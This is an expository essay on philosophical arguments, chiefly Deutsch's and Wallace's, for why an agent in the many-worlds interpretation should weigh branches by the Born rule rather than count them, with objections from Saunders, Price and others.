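Suppose an agent who accepts the many-worlds interpretation is about to make a measurement that will leave two branches, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1. Someone offers her a ticket that costs 0.3 units and pays 1 unit in the lower-weight branch. If she weights her successors by branch, the ticket is worth 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 units, and she refuses it. If she counts them equally, one of her two successors wins, so the ticket is worth 0.5 units and she buys it. Counting is appealing because each branch contains a version of her, and neither version can feel her branch's weight.

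Suppose the winning successor later makes another measurement that splits her branch into nine. Nine of the ten successors will then have the winnings, so counting branches gives the ticket a value of 0.9, although nothing the agent cares about has changed. Weighing the branches still gives 0.1, because the nine new branches share the weight of the old one. *The Everett Interpretation* (2021) concludes that naive counting isn't a coherent probability rule.

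A counter could try to fix this by treating the outcomes of each measurement as equally likely at the time of that measurement. The nine later branches would then get 1/18 each, and the ticket would stay at 0.5. Saunders (2022), in *Branch-counting in the Everett interpretation of quantum mechanics*, calls this the "equi-outcome rule" and finds a different fault in it. Under the rule, the ticket is worth 0.5 even if the lighter branch has a weight of one in a trillion, but nothing if the weight is exactly zero. In practice nobody can line up a particle and a detector precisely enough to make the weight of the unwanted outcome exactly zero, so the rule would give the same answer however carefully someone prepared the particle.

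### From equal weights to unequal ones

In *Quantum Theory of Probability and Decisions* (1999), the physicist David Deutsch argued that a rational agent has to use the weights, even if she starts with no beliefs about probability. He begins with a game that pays x on one of two equally weighted outcomes and y on the other. Let V be the most she would pay to play.

1. Subtract x + y from both payoffs. The game now pays −y on the first outcome and −x on the second. Deutsch assumes that payoffs add, so this game is worth V − x − y.
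2. Consider the banker in the original game, who receives −x on the first outcome and −y on the second. Deutsch assumes that the two sides of a bet have opposite values, so the banker's position is worth −V.
3. The two new games have the same payoffs on opposite outcomes. Since the outcomes have equal weights, the games have the same value.

So V − x − y = −V, which gives V = (x + y)/2. A ticket that pays 1 on one outcome and 0 on the other is worth 0.5.

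Barnum, Caves and colleagues objected in *Quantum Probability from Decision Theory?* (1999) that Deutsch's derivation contains hidden assumptions about probability. The philosopher David Wallace replied in *Quantum Probability and Decision Theory, Revisited* (2002) that their criticism works if only one outcome occurs, but is questionable if both do. He also pointed out that Deutsch tacitly assumed the agent doesn't care which physical process carries out a given measurement.

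Wallace (2009) derives that premise from ten axioms in *A formal proof of the Born rule from decision-theoretic assumptions*. The first four below concern the acts available to the agent, and the other six concern her preferences.

| Axiom | Content |
|---|---|
| Reward availability | She can always give all her successors the same reward |
| Branching availability | She can make a measurement with any set of weights |
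| Erasure | Successors with the same reward can discard everything else they know and end up in the same physical state |
| Problem continuity | If an act is available, so are very slight variations on it |
| Ordering | Her preferences form a consistent ranking |
| Diachronic consistency | She doesn't disagree now with what all her future selves will prefer |
| Microstate indifference | She doesn't care about microscopic details that make no difference to the macroscopic state |
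| Branching indifference | She doesn't care about a measurement that changes none of her successors' rewards |
| State supervenience | Her preferences depend only on the physical state that an act leaves her branch in |
| Solution continuity | Very slight changes to two acts don't reverse her preference between them |

In the equal-weight case, an agent chooses between a ticket that pays on spin up and one that pays on spin down. If her successors erase every record of the result after the measurement and keep only the money, either ticket leaves one branch with the reward and an equally heavy one without it. The physical state is the same for both tickets, so by state supervenience she is indifferent between them when the records are erased. Her successors don't mind the erasure, so by diachronic consistency she doesn't either, and the original tickets are equally good too. With weights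 of 0.9 and 0.1, the argument fails because one ticket leaves the reward in the heavy branch and the other leaves it in the light one.

To handle unequal weights, the agent imagines that her successor in the heavy branch makes another measurement with nine equally weighted outcomes. The successor doesn't care whether this measurement happens, so the agent doesn't either. The agent now has ten branches, each with a weight of 0.1, and the ticket pays in one of them. Deutsch's result extends to any number of equal branches, so the ticket is worth 0.1.

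The later measurement that raised the counter's value to 0.9 doesn't change the ticket's value here. It leaves nine light branches, each with a weight of 1/90. If the heavy branch then splits into 81, there are 90 equal branches, nine of which pay, and the ticket is again worth 9/90 = 0.1. Deutsch extends the result to irrational weights by approximating them from above and below.

An agent who counts branches cannot satisfy both branching indifference and diachronic consistency. In the original example, she would pay up to 0.4 in advance to have the winning branch split into nine, although the winner herself would pay nothing for it. The philosopher David Albert offered a less serious rival rule that multiplies each branch's weight by the agent's body mass there, somewhat like the earlier proposal to weight brains by their mass. If the ticket's winner were twice as heavy as the loser, its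 value would rise to 0.2/1.1, or about 0.18. An agent who followed this rule would want her lucky successors to gain weight and her unlucky ones to lose it, whatever they themselves wanted.

Wallace thinks that a rational agent can't tolerate such conflicts, because acting takes time and she branches trillions of times a second. Critics have mostly accepted his mathematics and disputed his axioms. *Decision Theory is a Red Herring for the Many Worlds Interpretation* (2008) objects that he proves only that his assumptions imply the Born rule. After an earlier check of the formal steps, *Analysis of Wallace's Proof of the Born Rule in Everettian Quantum Mechanics* (Mandolesi, 2018) criticizes the concepts and axioms, and denies that the proof shows it would be rational to use the rule.

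Another argument uses self-locating credence. After the measurement but before she looks at the result, the agent doesn't know which branch she is in. *Decoherence, Branching, and the Born Rule in a Mixed-State Everettian Multiverse* (2023) uses a symmetry between two experimental set-ups to argue that she should then give equal credence to two branches of equal weight.

### How many branches there are

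Branching indifference is the axiom that someone who counts branches is most likely to reject. Wanting more successors doesn't seem irrational, and Wallace accepts that indifference isn't obvious for every kind of branching. His main defence is that quantum mechanics doesn't define a number of successors to care about.

Branches come from decoherence, the process in which contact with air, light and other surroundings stops different macroscopic states from interfering. Decoherence happens continuously, and how finely to describe the results is a choice. A coarse description might have one branch where the pointer is on the left, while a finer one divides that branch by the pointer's exact position or the motion of the nearby air. The number of branches fluctuates wildly as the description gets finer, until at some vague point the pieces interfere again and are no longer separate branches.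 The weights of the pieces always add up to the same total weight for "the pointer is on the left".

A preference about the number of branches would then be a preference about someone's choice of description. Wallace adds that even if there were such a number, nobody could act on a preference about it, because they would have to track every microscopic event that caused branching for the rest of time. He compares this to wanting to date someone with a prime number of atoms in their body. Anyone who said they wanted this would have to choose whom to date on other grounds, which would be a better guide to what they wanted.

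Saunders finds it worrying to say that there are many worlds but no fact about how many. He proposes a new way to count them, by dividing the quantum state into pieces of equal amplitude. With pieces of weight 0.001, the heavy branch in the example contains 900 and the light one 100. With pieces of weight 0.0001, they contain 9,000 and 1,000. The numbers depend on the chosen weight, but apart from rounding errors their ratio stays the same and matches the Born rule. Splitting the winning branch into nine sorts its pieces into nine groups without changing how many there are. Boltzmann counted the microscopic states of a gas in a similar way, by dividing the possible states into cells of equal volume.

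On Saunders's rule, counting and weighing agree, and the ticket is worth 100/1,000 = 0.1. But the rule still needs a reason for treating two pieces of equal amplitude as equally important. *Many Retrocausal Worlds* (2025) objects that this doesn't follow from Saunders's view of probability or from the basic postulates of quantum mechanics. Saunders himself uses Deutsch's symmetry argument for this step. His rule gives an attractive picture of what the weights measure, but it still needs a separate argument for using them.

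*Everett and the Born Rule* (2008) draws the opposite conclusion from the same facts. It argues that if all branches are equally real, they should have equal weight. Experimental statistics would then be unpredictable, because the number of branches is so complicated and unstable. Since the statistics are in fact predictable, the paper concludes that Everett's theory is false. This objection is serious if equal treatment of branches is the default, but less convincing if there is no number of branches, because "treat each branch equally" then gives no guidance.

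### Three kinds of branching universe

Wallace's unpublished paper *Three kinds of branching universe* (2005) separates the features that his argument needs. He has since warned readers not to assume that he still endorses the paper.

A "minimal" branching universe consists only of a tree of branches. In such a universe, the erasure argument implies that any two branches from the same split are equally important. Suppose the universe splits into heads and tails, and the heads branch later splits in two. Heads gets a weight of 1/2, because the first split was two-way. But if a single three-way split produces the same three final branches, heads gets 2/3. Once the successors have erased their records, the two futures are identical, so the agent has to value them equally, but the different weights make this impossible. Wallace concludes that in a minimal universe with frequent branching, no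 strategy is rational.

In a "weighted" universe, each branch has a number called its weight, and when a branch splits, the weights of the new branches sum to the weight of the original. This removes the contradiction, because equal weights after the first split and equal weights at the end now describe different universes. But Wallace objects that an agent might still want more successors. He also argues that if a detector displayed the weight of her branch on a dial, none of her successors would care about the reading, so it's hard to see why she should care about it beforehand.

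In an "emergent" universe, the tree is only an approximate description of something deeper, and there is no finest description. Wallace thinks this solves both problems. The successors have no definite number that someone could want to increase, and no successor has a weight of her own, because any branch she might point to can be divided further. Weights belong to events such as "the ticket wins", so nobody could build the detector. Quantum mechanics describes a universe of this kind. Its weights also come from the same mathematical structure that defines the quantum state, so nobody has to add them afterwards.

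Classical copying is much more like the minimal universe. Suppose a machine makes two copies of a woman, gives one of them 1 unit, and then replaces the winner with nine copies, each with 1 unit. There are now ten people, and anybody can count them. No law of physics divides a fixed weight among the nine, though some of the proposals for computers would assign them a fixed weight. So the woman can coherently care how many copies there are. If value adds up across copies, the second round of copying has turned 1 unit into 9, while the nine branches of the quantum winner still have a total weight of 0.1.

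Copying can also be rare, which weakens the case for diachronic consistency. Wallace says it may be callous, but not irrational, to copy oneself, send the copy to do something dangerous and take steps to stop him from shirking. The plan makes sense because the copy can do something useful for the original, which a successor in another branch can't do because the branches no longer affect each other.

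An agent may have to deal with both quantum branches and repeated decisions within a branch. If a quantum measurement replaces the coin in the Sleeping Beauty problem, heads and tails each have a weight of 1/2, but Beauty still wakes twice within the tails branch. She can use Wallace's argument to weigh the two branches, but not to decide whether to count one ticket or two after tails.

### Caring how the outcomes are spread

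Price (2008) argues in *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* that a rational agent might not want to add up her successors' fortunes, with or without weights. He imagines losing his right leg to a shark. A hospital offers to replace it, and he accepts a small risk that the operation will leave him with no legs. Then he learns that the surgeons will make a reversed copy of his whole body, take the leg from the copy, and leave a legless twin in another ward. Price is much less happy with this than with the risk, and hearing that the other ward is in a branch of very low weight doesn't help. He suggests that people might reasonably refuse to cause some of their successors pain in order to give others pleasure.

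Wallace replies that the agent can express much of this by changing her utilities. Suppose an act gives her 1 unit in a branch of weight 0.99 and causes suffering worth −50 in a branch of weight 0.01. The total is 0.99 − 0.50 = 0.49, so she accepts. If she thinks that is callous, she can set the suffering at −100, which makes the total −0.01, so she refuses. She would still accept the act if the bad branch had a tenth of the weight. To refuse however small the weight was, she would have to treat the suffering as infinitely bad, which violates continuity. Wallace points out that infinite utilities cause the same problem in ordinary decision theory, and that his proof could be extended to allow them.

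That works for an agent who is horrified by one very bad outcome, but not for one who cares about equality. Price describes a parent who can leave $1,000 to each of seven children, or $1,100 to six of them and $1,000 to the seventh. Nobody is worse off under the second will, but many people would think it unjust. If the seven were successors in equally heavy branches, each of the six would take the extra $100, since refusing it wouldn't help the seventh. Diachronic consistency then requires the agent to choose the unequal distribution.

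Adam Elga suggested that someone might want variety among her successors, with one becoming a physicist and another a musician. Wallace similarly replies that if the agent prefers physics, her musical successor has good reason to switch to it. If that successor doesn't want to switch, she must value being a musician while another successor is a physicist, and the agent should list that as a separate outcome with its own utility.

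But the lucky six take the extra $100 only if they care about nothing outside their own branches. A successor who remembered the seventh and still minded the inequality might refuse it, and then her earlier and later preferences wouldn't conflict. Wallace's state supervenience rules out such a successor, because it makes preferences depend only on the state of one's own branch. Price says that the axioms beg the question. Many worlds gives people something new to care about, the whole collection of branches, and he doesn't think rationality can forbid this. That seems right. Wallace has a strong case against counting branches, but a weaker one against caring how rewards are spread over them by weight.

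Hilary Greaves treats the weights as a measure of how much to care about each successor. She replies to Price that the successors, unlike the seven children, are all the agent herself. Price answers that decision theory has never depended on whether the people affected are the agent. People make wills, for example, and what matters is what they care about when they choose.

Some defenders of many worlds think they don't need to prove that rational agents use the branch weights. In 1996, the philosopher David Papineau proposed that they stipulate it. He argued that this would leave many worlds no worse off, because nobody has a good explanation of why objective probabilities should guide people in a single world either. Wallace agrees that ordinary decision theory just postulates the link between probability and rational choice, but he thinks many worlds does better because the link can be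 proved there.

Price denies that quantum branching is like ordinary risk. Before an ordinary operation, a patient gives little thought to the version of himself who wakes up with no legs, because that man will probably never exist. Under the many-worlds interpretation, that man will certainly exist, and the low weight of his branch doesn't reduce his pain.
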